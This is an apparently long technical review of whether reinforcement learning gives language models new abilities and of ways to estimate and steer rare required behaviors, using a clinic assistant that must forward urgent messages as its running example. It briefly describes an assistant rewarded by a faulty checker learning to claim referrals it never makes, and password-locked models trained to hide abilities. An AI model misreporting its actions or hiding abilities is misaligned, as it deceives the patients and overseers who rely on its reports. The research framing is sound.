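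On a graph of pass@k against k, the trained model starts well ahead, but the base model overtakes it at larger k. This crossing shows that training made right answers to some questions harder to reach. Training may still have taught the model to solve other questions, since losses on some questions can hide gains on others. A question that either model fails to solve may also still be within its reach, since a larger k might turn up an answer.

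Luck matters too when k is large. Answers in AIME, an American mathematics competition, are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 1,024 random guesses per problem would include at least one correct answer for 64 percent of the problems.

### The dispute over new abilities

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, compared open models before and after reinforcement learning on mathematics, programming and visual problems. The trained models solved more problems when given one attempt, but the base models solved more when given tens or hundreds. On Minerva, a mathematics benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters was about 9 points ahead at 128 attempts. In a separate training run, the share of training problems solved in one attempt rose from 26.1 to 42.5 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell.

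To rule out lucky guesses, the researchers read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions the models had solved. On grade-school problems, the base model reasoned correctly at least once for 24 of 25 questions, and the trained model for 23. On AIME, the base model did so for five of the six questions the researchers could judge.

Wen, Liu and Zheng (2026) interpret such results differently in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*. They argue that training promotes correct reasoning and reduces spurious guesses. They also report that it can extend what a model solves in both mathematics and programming. If some of a base model's successes are guesses, losing them does not make the model less capable. This objection is weaker for Yue and colleagues' programming results, where the curves also crossed, because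 a program rarely passes a full set of tests by luck.

Another objection is that most training runs are too short. ProRL, a 2025 recipe for prolonged reinforcement learning, uses more steps and more varied tasks. It also penalizes the model for moving away from a reference copy, which it periodically resets. According to *How New Reasoning Strategies Emerge in RL Post-Training* (2026), ProRL's developers argue that the trained model could solve some problems that the base model had failed despite extensive sampling.

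Wu and colleagues, who include four of ProRL's authors, tested this on individual questions, drawing 1,024 to 16,384 samples for most of them. A later ProRL model solved 48 questions that its base model had not, but failed on 175 that the base model had solved. Chance accounts for some of these changes, since a question that a model is expected to solve about once in all its samples may be solved in one run and missed in the next. But sampling the same model twice would produce roughly equal numbers of gains and losses, so chance does not explain why there were more than three times as many losses as gains.

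The gains in reliability were much larger. On a difficult graph-coloring task, ProRL raised accuracy on a single attempt from 12 to 96 percent, though both the base and trained models reached 100 percent with 2,048 attempts. On the leg-counting puzzle, the trained model scored 28 percent with one attempt and only 30 percent with 1,024, while the base model reached 40 percent with 1,024. On three other puzzle tasks, an earlier ProRL model kept its lead up to the largest number of attempts tested, which fits the claim that long training sometimes makes new solutions reachable.

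*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) reports a larger gain. A model with 4 billion parameters solved none of a family of puzzles within 128 attempts, and reinforcement learning in stages raised its success rate to 100 percent. The starting figure counts only complete solutions. If partly correct solutions earned some reward, the model had rewards to learn from before it first solved a puzzle completely.

In *MATH-Beyond*, Mayilvahanan, Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 181 problems that at least one of their models had failed to solve in 1,024 attempts. They test each trained model on the problems its own base model failed, and count every solution as an expansion of what the model can solve. This favors the trained model, because a second run of the base model would probably solve a few of those problems by chance. Even so, a ProRL model and another reinforcement-trained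 model did poorly.

### What experiments in 2026 added

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *What RL Brings to Reasoning*, found the crossing again on 120 AIME problems. They also built a hybrid that generates text with the base model but uses the trained model's top token wherever the two models' top tokens differ, at about 4 percent of positions.

| | pass@1 | pass@16 | pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|
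| Base model | 10.3% | 31.0% | 61.6% |
| Trained model | 19.8% | 39.4% | 61.4% |
| Hybrid | 19.0% | 41.7% | 67.5% |

The hybrid's lead over the trained model at 256 attempts is statistically significant, but its lead over the base model is not. Training had thus taught the model useful choices that did not show up in its own pass@256. Zhang and colleagues caution that this does not show that training created solutions the base model could never reach.

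Forcing the base model to begin with "Alright," the trained model's usual opening, recovered 35 percent of the improvement in pass@1 without a second model. Inserting "Wait" by a fixed rule, to imitate how the trained model checks its work, cut the base model's accuracy by more than half. An operator can copy an opening at run time, but it is harder to write a rule for when the model should stop and check its work.

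*What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 grade-school problems that a small model newly answered correctly after training. The base model could already solve all of them within 64 samples, with an average success rate of 23.5 percent per sample. The paper also found that short training mostly improved formatting, while longer training added a modest gain in reasoning. *What Broke & Why* (2026) describes a team that canceled a long training run after its base model solved 20 of 30 problems in 64 attempts and its trained model solved 19. A one-problem difference is too small to show which model can solve more problems, and the team notes that it did not test ProRL's recipe.

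Training with outside examples gave clearer gains. In each of three rounds, Cai and colleagues picked ten problems that a model needed little more than 32 samples to solve and ten that lay just beyond its limit of 256 samples. They trained the model on a teacher's solutions to these problems and then applied reinforcement learning. Across five models and three benchmarks, this raised pass@256 by an average of 9.8 points, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by 0.5. The trained models solved 226 of the 538 problems that the base models had failed, and failed only about 38 that the base models had solved.

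The main comparison changes both the teacher's examples and the choice of training problems, so it does not show which mattered more. Some starting scores are suspiciously low. One model already trained to reason solved only 15.2 percent of the problems on a standard mathematics test on its first attempt, so part of the improvement may have come from learning to finish within the length limit or format answers correctly.

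But other comparisons support training on examples. Yue and colleagues found that a model trained on a stronger model's reasoning solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts they tested. Wu and colleagues trained copies of one model on the same dataset, using either supervised fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. On the Minerva benchmark, reinforcement learning scored higher with one attempt per problem (40.8 to 36.0 percent), but supervised fine-tuning scored higher with 256 (66.9 to 55.2 percent).

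*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, concludes that the outcome depends on how close a task is to the limit of the base model's ability. This agrees with the arithmetic of failed samples. It is still unclear how often long training takes a model past that limit without outside examples. This is especially uncertain for the largest models, because these experiments used models of at most 32 billion parameters.

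### Which costs coverage determines

Foster and colleagues explain why better exploration only partly solves the problem. Ordinary online training scores whatever the current model produces, so with poor coverage it may need an enormous number of both samples and scores. The XPO algorithm adds an exploration bonus, and the number of scores it needs depends on the desired accuracy and the number of features that describe a response, but not on coverage. This result does not establish whether a computer can carry out the algorithm's updates efficiently.

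The paper's algorithm, SpannerSampling, uses more computation so that it needs fewer scores. It draws many pairs of responses from the base model but requests scores only when a pair differs in a way that earlier scored pairs do not. In the clinic, a nurse would score a few drafts that offer appointment slots, then skip similar drafts until one did something new, such as forwarding the message. The algorithm then fits a reward model to the scores and uses it to choose among further drafts, ignoring its estimates where the scores don't support them well enough.

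This saves the nurse's time but not computing time, because the number of drafts still grows with the largest ratio of the target's probabilities to the base model's. Even after learning ends, the system may need about as many drafts as this ratio for every response it sends, so learning does not make the rare behavior quick to produce.

Updating the model during learning does not avoid the lower bound on samples described earlier. In the proof of that bound, one good response is hidden among many. An adjusted model seldom produces this response unless the adjustment already points almost exactly toward it. The learner must therefore try an exponential number of adjustments or sample from the base model until the response appears. A demonstration avoids the bound because a person can write the hidden response down, whereas the learner in this framework can score only responses it has sampled.

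Foster and colleagues also argued that methods that explore only by sampling from adjusted models, as XPO does, cannot be efficient in both scores and computation. Their theorem assumed a randomized version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, which holds that solving the logic problem 3-SAT takes exponential time. OpenAI proved the hypothesis false in October 2026, as Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) recounts. Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) also refutes it, with an algorithm that uses no randomness and so refutes the randomized version too. The theorem's assumption is therefore false, but its conclusion could still be true, and faster algorithms for 3-SAT do not by themselves provide an efficient way to train. The lower bound on samples is unaffected because its proof counts draws without using the hypothesis.

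On long tasks, the learner can need fewer samples if it can restart from any partial response and the target model differs from the base model by a suitable adjustment at each step. The number of samples then depends on the action-level coefficient, which is far smaller for tasks like the clinic's twenty-step protocol.

### From mathematics to safety rules

None of these experiments trained a model to meet a safety requirement. Demonstrations are easier to obtain for safety rules than for mathematics problems, but reliable rewards are harder to obtain. A competition problem may be hard to solve, but its answer is easy to check. At the clinic, a doctor can write a proper referral in a minute, but finding out whether the assistant handled a real patient well may require following up with the nurse.

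Even checkers that grade math answers make mistakes. Mayilvahanan and colleagues list seven kinds, including rejecting a corrected answer because the checker reads only the first answer. When a checker applies safety rules, wrongly accepting responses is especially dangerous during training. If one draft in 10,000 is a proper referral and the checker accepts 1 percent of bad drafts, nearly all the rewards go to bad drafts, as in rejection sampling, and the assistant may learn to announce referrals that it never makes. If demonstrations first raise the share of proper referrals to one half, about 99 percent of the rewards go to good drafts. This is a strong reason to begin with demonstrations, even when reinforcement learning would eventually produce the behavior without them.

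People in the two fields also want different results. Training that only makes existing solutions more reliable is disappointing to someone who hopes that models will discover new mathematics. For the clinic, it may be exactly what the rule requires, because a patient gets one reply, not the best of 256. Losing rarer solutions could still cause problems later, because a model trained hard for today's rules may produce fewer of the behaviors that next year's rules will require, and so become harder to steer.

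Demonstrations also don't determine how broadly the model will generalize the behavior. An assistant trained on fifty referrals for chest pain may still offer a Thursday appointment to a patient who writes that "an elephant is sitting on me." Success on held-out mathematics problems is weak evidence of this kind of generalization because those problems closely resemble the training problems.

### Choosing among the remedies

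If the assistant already makes a proper referral in 2 percent of drafts, the clinic can use reinforcement learning to make referrals more frequent. About 15 percent of groups of eight drafts contain a success, which is enough to learn from. Best-of-N with about 150 drafts would also usually find one, so the clinic can choose between generating extra drafts for every message and training and validating the model again once. Both methods need a checker that can tell whether a draft actually makes a referral or only says it does.

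If referrals occur once in a million drafts, the clinic should supply new data. Staff can write examples covering many symptoms and phrasings, fine-tune the model on them, and then use reinforcement learning if the behavior is still unreliable. They should then test the assistant on symptoms the examples left out and on its old duties, since training on a narrow set of examples can damage other skills. When the original weights must stay fixed, a compromise is to train a small additional network on human corrections, which still supplies new data.

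The clinic could also have a separate program detect urgent messages, forward them and send the confirmation. The assistant's probability of making a referral would then no longer matter, and software could confirm that each message arrived. The program would still have to recognize urgent messages, including the one about the elephant. This approach suits a rule that requires one definite action. It would be much less useful for a rule about how the assistant should question a frightened patient, because the program would have to conduct the conversation itself.

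## Tests for whether the required behavior is within reach

Before deciding between steering and new training data, an operator needs to know whether the frozen model produces the required behavior often enough. In theory this depends on coverage, which is hard to measure. A concentrability coefficient compares the data with a target policy, but in most problems nobody knows a good one in advance, and the coverage profile has the same drawback. Chen and colleagues note an exception when the target is a teacher model with known probabilities, which an operator can compare directly with the frozen model's.

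In *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) recommends estimating substitutes for coverage when a policy is learned from logs, and withholding the policy if they look poor. One substitute is the ratio between how often the policy takes an action and how often the log contains it. The log frequency can come from a density model, which estimates how common each kind of record is. Another substitute is the ridge leverage score, which is high when an action combines features in a way the log seldom shows. Both measures detect unfamiliar actions, but they can give reassuring scores to familiar actions that break a new rule, such as the recorded deliveries across lawns.

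### Counting compliant drafts

The problem is much easier when the rule is known and a checker can reliably test compliance. The clinic can use its own assistant, restricted to compliant responses, as the target instead of having to find the best possible assistant. Coverage then depends only on p, which the clinic can estimate by sampling drafts and measuring the fraction that comply.

Suppose it draws n drafts for one message and none complies. The probability of this is (1 − p)^n. Ruling out every p for which that probability is below 5 percent gives, with 95 percent confidence,

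p ≤ 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n.

If each draft has probability p of complying, the clinic needs about 3/p drafts for a 95 percent chance of at least one compliant draft. If p is at most 3/n, it needs at least about n drafts. After 1,000 failures, the clinic can conclude that it would need at least about 1,000 more drafts to be reasonably sure of a proper referral. If it has time for only sixteen while the patient waits, it can't rely on plain sampling for this message.

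However many drafts fail, the failures can't prove that p is zero or put an upper limit on how many drafts the clinic would need. A single success also leaves p very uncertain. If one of 1,000 drafts complies, the 95 percent confidence interval for p runs from about 1 in 40,000 to 1 in 180, so the number of drafts needed could be from about 540 to 118,000.

The drafts must also be independent and come from the system as the clinic will use it, with the same prompt and sampling settings. Hossain and colleagues' maze runs do not meet this condition because the robot never sampled its actions.

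### Messages hidden by an average

If the clinic instead draws one draft for each of 1,000 messages and all fail, the bound of 0.3 percent applies to the average p across messages. A few of those messages might still get a proper referral most of the time. Likewise, p can be close to zero for some messages even when the average is high.

How much a larger budget helps depends on the messages that rarely get a compliant draft. If p is the chance that a single draft for a message complies, the share of messages without a compliant draft after k drafts each is the average of (1 − p)^k. For large k, nearly all of that share comes from messages with p around 1/k or less. *More Bang for the Buck* (2026) derives that if the density of p near zero is proportional to p^(α−1), the share shrinks in proportion to k^(−α). With α at 0.3, halving the share takes about ten times as many drafts. If p is exactly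 zero for some messages, they will never get a compliant draft, however large the budget.

Estimating p for each message and putting the estimate into the formula for k drafts does not solve the problem. The result is biased, as simulations in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025) show. Suppose p is 0.001 and the clinic draws 100 drafts. About 90 percent of the time, it finds no referral and predicts that 1,000 drafts would contain none either. The rest of the time, it estimates p at 0.01 or more and predicts almost certain success. The predicted chance of at least one referral in 1,000 drafts averages about 10 percent, while the true chance is 63 percent.

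*Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) studies how to divide a limited number of samples among problems to predict success with far more attempts, and tests its predictions against 10,000 samples per problem. Such forecasts can help with planning, but they assume that a pattern continues among the hardest cases, where the clinic has the least data.

### When the checker makes mistakes

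Let s be the share of compliant drafts that the checker accepts and f the share of noncompliant ones it accepts. As *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) sets out, the share of all drafts it accepts is

a = s · p + f · (1 − p), so p = (a − f)/(s − f).

This correction is the Rogan–Gladen estimator. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends estimating s and f from a separate set of labeled responses and reporting a confidence interval with the result.

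For rare behavior, the interval is often too wide to be useful. Suppose the checker accepts every proper referral and 1 percent of bad drafts, and it accepts 103 drafts out of 10,000. The formula gives a p of 0.03 percent. But chance alone could easily change the number accepted by twenty in either direction, so p could be anywhere from zero to 0.2 percent, even if the clinic knew f exactly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) adds that the correction becomes unstable when s − f is small, meaning that the checker barely distinguishes good responses from bad. Here, it is better for a nurse to read the 103 accepted drafts and count the real referrals.

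If the checker accepts nothing, the bound on p becomes 3/(s · n), because the checker accepts at least a share s · p of all drafts on average. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines language models as judges of agents that handle customers' transactions, reports that its judge caught about 20 percent of problem patterns. With s at 0.2, a thousand rejected drafts show only that p is below 1.5 percent, and if s is unknown, they put no limit on p. The paper therefore concludes that a judge's rate of 0 percent doesn't limit the true rate unless people supply independent data.

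Measuring s requires examples of compliant responses, which the clinic may not have if its assistant never writes any. Staff can write some, but a checker that recognizes a nurse's clear prose may still reject an oddly worded referral from the assistant. Checking the nurse's inbox for referrals avoids this problem.

### Estimating probabilities too small to count

Even when p is too small for sampling to work, its size can matter, for instance in determining whether reinforcement learning would find any successes to reinforce. But estimating such a small p by counting successes is slow. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) estimate in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* that reliably measuring a probability around one in 100,000 takes around a million samples.

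A language model assigns a probability to any given response, so we can compute the probability of a referral written by the staff. This is a lower bound on p, the total probability of all compliant responses. A high value therefore shows that p is high, but a low value is inconclusive because the model may word its referrals differently.

Importance sampling draws from a different distribution q, under which the behavior is more common, and corrects for the difference. *Importance Sampling for Event Discovery via Guesswork* (2026) gives the standard estimate:

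p ≈ (1/n) · Σ π_ref(y)/q(y), with the sum over the compliant responses among n draws from q.

The clinic could use the same assistant, with the new rule in its prompt, as q. Suppose half of the drafts from q comply, and each compliant draft is 500,000 times less likely without the rule in the prompt. The estimate of p is then one in a million.

The estimate can fail if q seldom produces some kind of referral that the original model favors. According to *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026), the weights π_ref/q can then become extremely large, and the estimator may collapse even though q produces the behavior often. A common diagnostic is the effective sample size,

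(Σ w)² / Σ w²,

where w is the weight of each draw. If 999 referrals have a weight of 1 and one has a weight of 1,000, the effective sample size is only about 4, because a single draft accounts for half of the total. A low value is a clear warning, but a high value can be misleading. If the original assistant makes most of its referrals in a terse style that q never produces, the observed weights may all be similar and the estimate still far too low.

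The same diagnostic can estimate coverage when the target's probabilities are known. If an operator draws n responses from the frozen model and weights each by π/π_ref, the effective sample size is approximately n/C for large n, where C is the coverage coefficient. For the clinic's target, compliant drafts all have the same weight and the others have zero weight, so the effective sample size is the number of compliant drafts.

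Liu and colleagues' method samples only from the original model. It generates many replies in parallel, periodically copies promising ones and drops some of the others, and adjusts the weights so that their total stays the same. Suppose there are 100 unfinished replies, each with a weight of 0.01, and in one of them the model has begun to ask about breathing. The method might replace that reply with 50 copies, each with a weight of 0.0002, and keep 50 replies to represent the other 99. If five of the copies end in a referral and no other replies do, the estimate of p is 5 × 0.0002, or 0.001.

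Liu and colleagues prove that the estimate is correct on average no matter how the method groups unfinished replies. But an estimate that is correct on average can still be zero in almost every run, so the grouping has to pick out real signs of progress, which they do using the model's hidden states. The clinic's twenty-step protocol should suit the method, because a reply can be partly right. If compliance depends on a single improbable word at the start, there is no progress to detect before that word.

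In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) compare methods for estimating how likely small transformers are to produce a chosen token, for probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the token often found none and gave an estimate of zero. Another method recombined parts of hidden states as if they were independent, which avoided zeros but tended to overestimate. Parulekar and Liu consider overestimates the safer error in an audit for catastrophic risks. For a required behavior, underestimates are safer, because an overestimate could persuade the clinic to rely on referrals that its assistant almost never makes.

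### Forecasts from limited testing

In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) use a small set of queries to forecast the highest probability of a behavior across a much larger set. They measure the probability that each query produces the behavior and look at how the highest probabilities grow with the number of queries. They assume that each tenfold increase in queries multiplies the negative logarithm of the highest probability by the same factor. For example, if the cutoff for the top 1 percent of queries is a probability of one in a million and the cutoff for the top 0.1 percent is one in 10,000, the factor is 2/3. The forecast for the highest probability is then about 0.2 percent among 10,000 queries and 1.7 percent among 100,000.

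Researchers fitted this pattern to the ten highest probabilities among 100 to 1,000 queries and used it to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 queries. In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, 72 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. The method assumes that later queries come from the same distribution as the tested ones and that the test set is large enough to show the trend.

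For a hazard, the highest probability matters, since an attacker may need only one success. The clinic needs the rule to hold for every patient, so it cares more about the messages with the lowest p. It could still treat candidate system prompts as the queries and use the method to decide whether to keep looking for a better one. Jones and colleagues tried something similar when they forecast which of two models would find the more effective query on a fixed budget. They were right 63 percent of the time overall, compared with 54 percent for always choosing the more common answer. When the difference was large, they were right 79 percent of the time.

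Davidov, Feldman and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrated Predictive Lower Bounds on Time-to-Unsafe-Sampling in LLMs*, predict how many responses a model will give to a prompt before an unsafe one appears. Testing has to stop at some point, so for many prompts they know only that no unsafe response had appeared by then. Medical researchers face the same problem, called censoring, when a study ends before some patients have died. The researchers train a second model to predict the number from the prompt and calibrate it on separate prompts, so that the true number is at least as high as predicted for about 90 percent of new prompts.

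The test used 99,442 prompts and a language model of about one billion parameters, which generated roughly 30 million responses. The bounds held at close to the intended rate for every sampling budget tested. The guarantee assumes that new prompts resemble the calibration prompts and that a toxicity classifier's verdicts are correct. It also applies only to prompts as a whole, so an operator who selects the prompts with the longest predicted waits cannot expect 90 percent of those predictions to hold.

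The clinic could use this method to predict a minimum wait for a proper referral by replacing "unsafe" with "compliant." If the predicted minimum exceeds its budget, sampling will probably fail. The clinic would prefer a maximum wait, but the method cannot provide one in general. Holmes and Marandon (2024), in *Two-sided conformalized survival analysis*, explain that if observation always stops at the same point, the data contain no information about what happens later, so the only upper bound valid for every possible distribution is infinity. *Conformal Survival Bands for Risk Screening under Right-Censoring* (2025) likewise notes that most existing methods provide only lower bounds.

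Holmes and Marandon's method can give a finite upper bound for cases that closely resemble those in which the event occurred. If the clinic draws 500 drafts per message and usually finds a referral for "chest pain" but never for "tightness," it can bound the number of drafts needed to get a referral for new messages similar to the chest pain ones. It cannot do so for messages about tightness, because the first referral might come in draft 501 or never. Holmes and Marandon recommend one-sided bounds when censoring is common, as it will be for the clinic if referrals are rare.

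### A robot that can reject all its own plans

Yuan, Wu and Bajcsy (2026), in *When to Act, Ask, or Learn*, built a test for missing behavior into the steering system itself. Their starting point is the earlier system that chooses a suitable way to pick up a mug. When none of a robot's plans is suitable, such a system may still choose one of them. Theirs can reject them all, and works as follows:

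1. The frozen policy proposes ten plans, and a world model predicts the images that each would lead to.
2. A model that handles both images and language describes each outcome in words. The system merges identical descriptions and adds the option "none of the above."
3. The language model lists what the user might have meant and rates every option under each meaning. Combining these ratings gives each option a probability.
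4. The system keeps all the options whose probability is above a calibrated threshold.
5. If a single plan is left, the robot executes it. If several options are left, the robot asks the user a question. If only "none of the above" is left, it asks a person to take control.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, which uses labeled examples to turn unreliable confidence scores into sets with a known error rate. Yuan and colleagues labeled the right options in 80 scenarios and recorded, for each scenario, the lowest probability the system gave to any right option at any stage. To include all the right options in 85 percent of new scenarios, they set the threshold so that 69 of the 80 recorded probabilities would meet it. This is slightly more than 85 percent, to allow for the limited number of examples.

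The system was tested on two tasks with a real robot arm (placing a cup in one of two bins and inserting a block into one of two holes) and on a simulated task of fitting a nut onto a peg. The table gives success rates for the cup task, with 20 trials per cell.

| Method | Clear instructions | Ambiguous instructions |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen policy alone | 35% | 35% |
| Choosing among plans, no calibration | 80% | 50% |
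| Calibrated choice with questions | 85% | 65% |
| The same after residual training | 90% | 80% |

When instructions were clear, most of the gain came from choosing among ten plans. Calibration helped mainly with ambiguous requests, such as "just put the cup away," where it led the robot to ask which bin the user meant.

When no plan was suitable, a person guided the arm by hand. Yuan and colleagues then trained a small residual network to predict the difference between the person's movements and the frozen policy's, along with a classifier that decides when to apply the correction. To preserve the robot's old abilities, they took five of the ten plans from the frozen policy alone and allowed corrections in the other five. They then recalibrated the system. Although the original weights stayed fixed, the improvement came from new training data, so this stage goes beyond steering.

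Yuan and colleagues compared how much human help this method and two other ways of collecting corrections required. In HG-DAgger, a person watches the robot and intervenes whenever they choose. In EnsembleDAgger, the robot asks for help when several copies of its policy disagree about the next movement. The table gives the average share of steps that involved human help, counting each question as one step.

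| Task | Yuan and colleagues | HG-DAgger | EnsembleDAgger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cup (real robot) | 6% | 10% | 16% |
| Block (real robot) | 5% | 6% | 26% |
| Nut (simulated) | 5.8% | 20% | 27% |

Disagreement between copies is a poor sign of missing behavior because there may be several good ways to grasp a cup. The measure also understates the human effort HG-DAgger takes, since a person must watch even when no help is needed. With the same number of corrected runs, the two alternatives led to success rates of only 40 to 55 percent on the cup task. But neither chose among ten plans, so the difference in success rates does not show how much better Yuan and colleagues' corrections were.

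### What the conformal guarantee covers

The theorem guarantees that the remaining options will include all the right ones in at least 85 percent of scenarios. It assumes that new scenarios come from the same distribution as the calibration scenarios and that the descriptions accurately convey what the plans would do. Yuan and colleagues also assume that the world model's predictions are correct. They attribute weaker results on the block and nut tasks to that model's difficulty with precise contact.

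The guarantee is an average over all scenarios, so it does not ensure that the system detects missing behavior. In the real-robot calibration data, 10 to 12 of the 80 scenarios had clear instructions but no suitable plan at some stage. The 85 percent target allows the threshold to exclude a right option in 11 of the 80, so the system could meet its target while missing nearly all of those 10 to 12 scenarios. Yuan and colleagues report that their method reached the target while asking fewer needless questions than the alternatives, but only five or six of the 40 real-robot test scenarios were of this kind. Even if the system detected six out of six, the result would be compatible with a miss rate of up to 39 percent.

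The guarantee also allows sets that are too large. If the system keeps both "none of the above" and a bad plan, the set includes the right answer, but the system asks the user a question instead of requesting a correction. The user may then have to work out that the robot cannot do the task.

After residual training, the robot succeeded with the cup in 34 of 40 trials, up from 30. In the other six, it executed a failing plan. Before the training, it had executed a failing plan in only three trials and had correctly asked for help in six. These numbers are small, but for a safety rule, a rise in undetected failures could outweigh the four extra successes.

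In this experiment, "incapable" means that none of ten plans worked. By the zero-success bound, ten failures are compatible with a success rate of up to 26 percent per plan, so a few dozen more plans might have produced a success in some of these scenarios. The training demonstrations also included both bins and both holes. The experiment therefore shows how to detect that a familiar behavior is missing in a given situation, which is probably easier than teaching a robot something new.

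### Absent or only unelicited

A behavior that never appears in samples may be absent from the model, or the model may be able to produce it but only with a different input. Petrov and colleagues' larger transformer, for example, could combine two of its learned tasks, but only with a trained prefix. A better prompt or a little training may be enough to bring out a behavior the model can already produce, while an absent one calls for substantial new data or a separate program.

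The easiest test is to vary the prompt. The clinic can state the rule in several ways, explain the reason for it, give examples, or ask the assistant to assess urgency before replying. If one version raises p from nearly zero to one half on new messages, the assistant was already capable of the behavior, but the earlier prompt didn't elicit it. Any examples in the prompt should cover different symptoms from those in the test messages, because otherwise the assistant may only be copying.

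Jones and colleagues warn that optimizing prompts to find a behavior can give both false positives and false negatives. A search may find an input too unusual to occur in practice, or it may cover the wrong inputs and find nothing. False positives are less serious when the behavior is required, because an operator can put a strange but effective system prompt into every conversation, provided it works with the messages patients actually send.

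When prompts fail, briefly fine-tuning a copy of the model can give more evidence of whether the behavior is within reach. Suppose an assistant fine-tuned on ten examples of forwarding messages about chest pain also starts forwarding messages about slurred speech and numb arms. The examples contain little information about those symptoms, so the assistant could probably already recognize an emergency and only needed to learn to forward the message. If it forwards only messages that mention chest pain, the examples may just have taught it to respond to that phrase.

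No fixed number of examples separates revealing a behavior from teaching it, but the clinic can compare its assistant with a model known to have the behavior. Jones and colleagues cite research on password-locked models, which developers train to hide an ability unless the prompt contains a password. The clinic could lock a model that makes good referrals and count how many examples it takes to restore good referrals without the password. If the clinic's assistant needs a similar number, that suggests it already had the behavior but wasn't showing it. If it needs a hundred times as many, the examples are probably teaching it something new. The comparison is rough, because a deliberately hidden ability may be easier to restore than one that never fully developed.

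### A practical sequence of tests

The clinic can start with the question it most needs to answer, whether the complete system works, and investigate causes only if it doesn't.

1. Write a check that looks at the result, such as whether the message is in the nurse's inbox, and try it on responses that should pass and responses that should fail.
2. Confirm that the assistant is able to act. If it has no tool for forwarding messages, or a length limit cuts off the confirmation, p is zero whatever the weights are.
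3. Run the steered system on 300 new messages with the real settings and budget. If every run succeeds, the failure rate on similar messages is below about 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the clinic can stop here. With sixteen drafts per message, this takes 4,800 drafts.
4. For the messages that failed, have a nurse read the drafts. If there were proper referrals among them, improve the checker. If there were none, draw more drafts to find out whether a larger budget would help.
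5. Try different prompts on some of the messages and test the best one on the rest.
6. If no prompt works, fine-tune a copy on a few examples and test it on symptoms they leave out.
7. In use, let the system reject all its drafts and pass the conversation to a person.

Each kind of test can give a false alarm, where a reachable behavior appears out of reach, or a miss, where an unreachable behavior appears within reach.

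| Test | Likely cause of a false alarm | Likely cause of a miss |
|---|---|---|
| Counting compliant drafts | Too few drafts, or a checker that rejects odd wording | A checker that accepts empty confirmations, or an average dominated by easy messages |
| Rare-event estimation | No run reaches the compliant responses | A method that overestimates small probabilities |
| Varying the prompt | Nobody tried the wording that works | The prompt gives away the answer, or works only on the test messages |
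| Brief fine-tuning | Too little training, or unsuitable settings | The examples taught the behavior |
| "None of the above" | All ten plans failed by chance, or the world model wrongly predicted failure | The system accepts a bad plan, or the situation differs from the calibration data |

If the test wrongly rules out steering, the clinic pays for training it didn't need, but if it wrongly approves steering, a patient with chest pain may wait for a nurse who never received her message. The clinic should therefore require stronger evidence to rely on steering than to give it up. It should also repeat the 300-message test whenever the rule, the prompt or the mix of patients changes, because the earlier result applies only to the system and kinds of messages tested.

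## Records from deployed systems and the case for runtime fixes

Operators often change a deployed system before anyone has run tests like these, because users are already complaining and adding a line to a system prompt takes minutes. Developers' accounts of recent incidents illustrate some of the good reasons for working this way, but include little information about how often a model produced the wanted behavior before the fix.

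### Speed and reversal

In April 2025, OpenAI changed ChatGPT's system prompt the same day it concluded that its latest update had gone wrong. Restoring the previous model took about 24 more hours, even though that model already existed. Collecting examples, training a new version and testing it would have taken much longer.

A prompt change is also easy to undo. If the new line causes trouble, the operator deletes it, and the system behaves as it did before. Operators can reverse training too if they keep the old weights, but they then lose every other improvement from the update.

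### Users who want different things

Steering also lets one model serve people whose requirements conflict. *Pluralistic AI Alignment Requires Inference-Time Multi-Objective Control*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, argues that developers cannot feasibly retrain a large model for each set of preferences, so control has to move from training to deployment. Even five objectives, such as helpfulness and brevity, allow 1,001 combinations of weights if the weights add up to 100 percent and vary in steps of 10. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, and OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* says that a single default cannot suit them all.

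The position paper separates objectives that users may trade off from constraints that should stay non-negotiable. Its argument for run-time control is much stronger for the objectives. A safety rule that applies to everyone takes one retraining, however many users there are, so the number of combinations of user preferences is no reason to avoid retraining. The paper also relies heavily on training, which it says should produce reusable representations of objectives and safety for run-time control to use.

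Developers can also prepare for different preferences during training. *One Model for All* (2026) describes a language model that developers train once and users then steer toward the trade-off they want. Developers then don't need a separate model for each preference, but the method helps only with objectives that someone thought of beforehand. Similarly, SaFormer and CAPS could adjust only to new limits on a known cost.

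Steering toward one preference can disturb others. *Spillover-Aware Multi-Value Steering for Pluralistic LLM Alignment* (2026) criticizes existing activation-steering methods for handling one concept at a time without checking what else changes. For example, if a patient asks the clinic's assistant for shorter replies, it might drop the confirmation that a nurse has her message along with the pleasantries. An operator should therefore test the safety rules at every setting users can select.

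### What an approval covers

Hossain and colleagues give the need for a new review as one reason to leave an approved policy alone. Under US rules for medical devices, however, steering doesn't exempt a manufacturer from review. A manufacturer must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration again when a change affects a device's intended use or could significantly affect its safety or effectiveness, according to the agency's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024). This test applies to the whole device, and a filter that changes which patients reach a nurse could significantly affect safety even if every weight stays the same.

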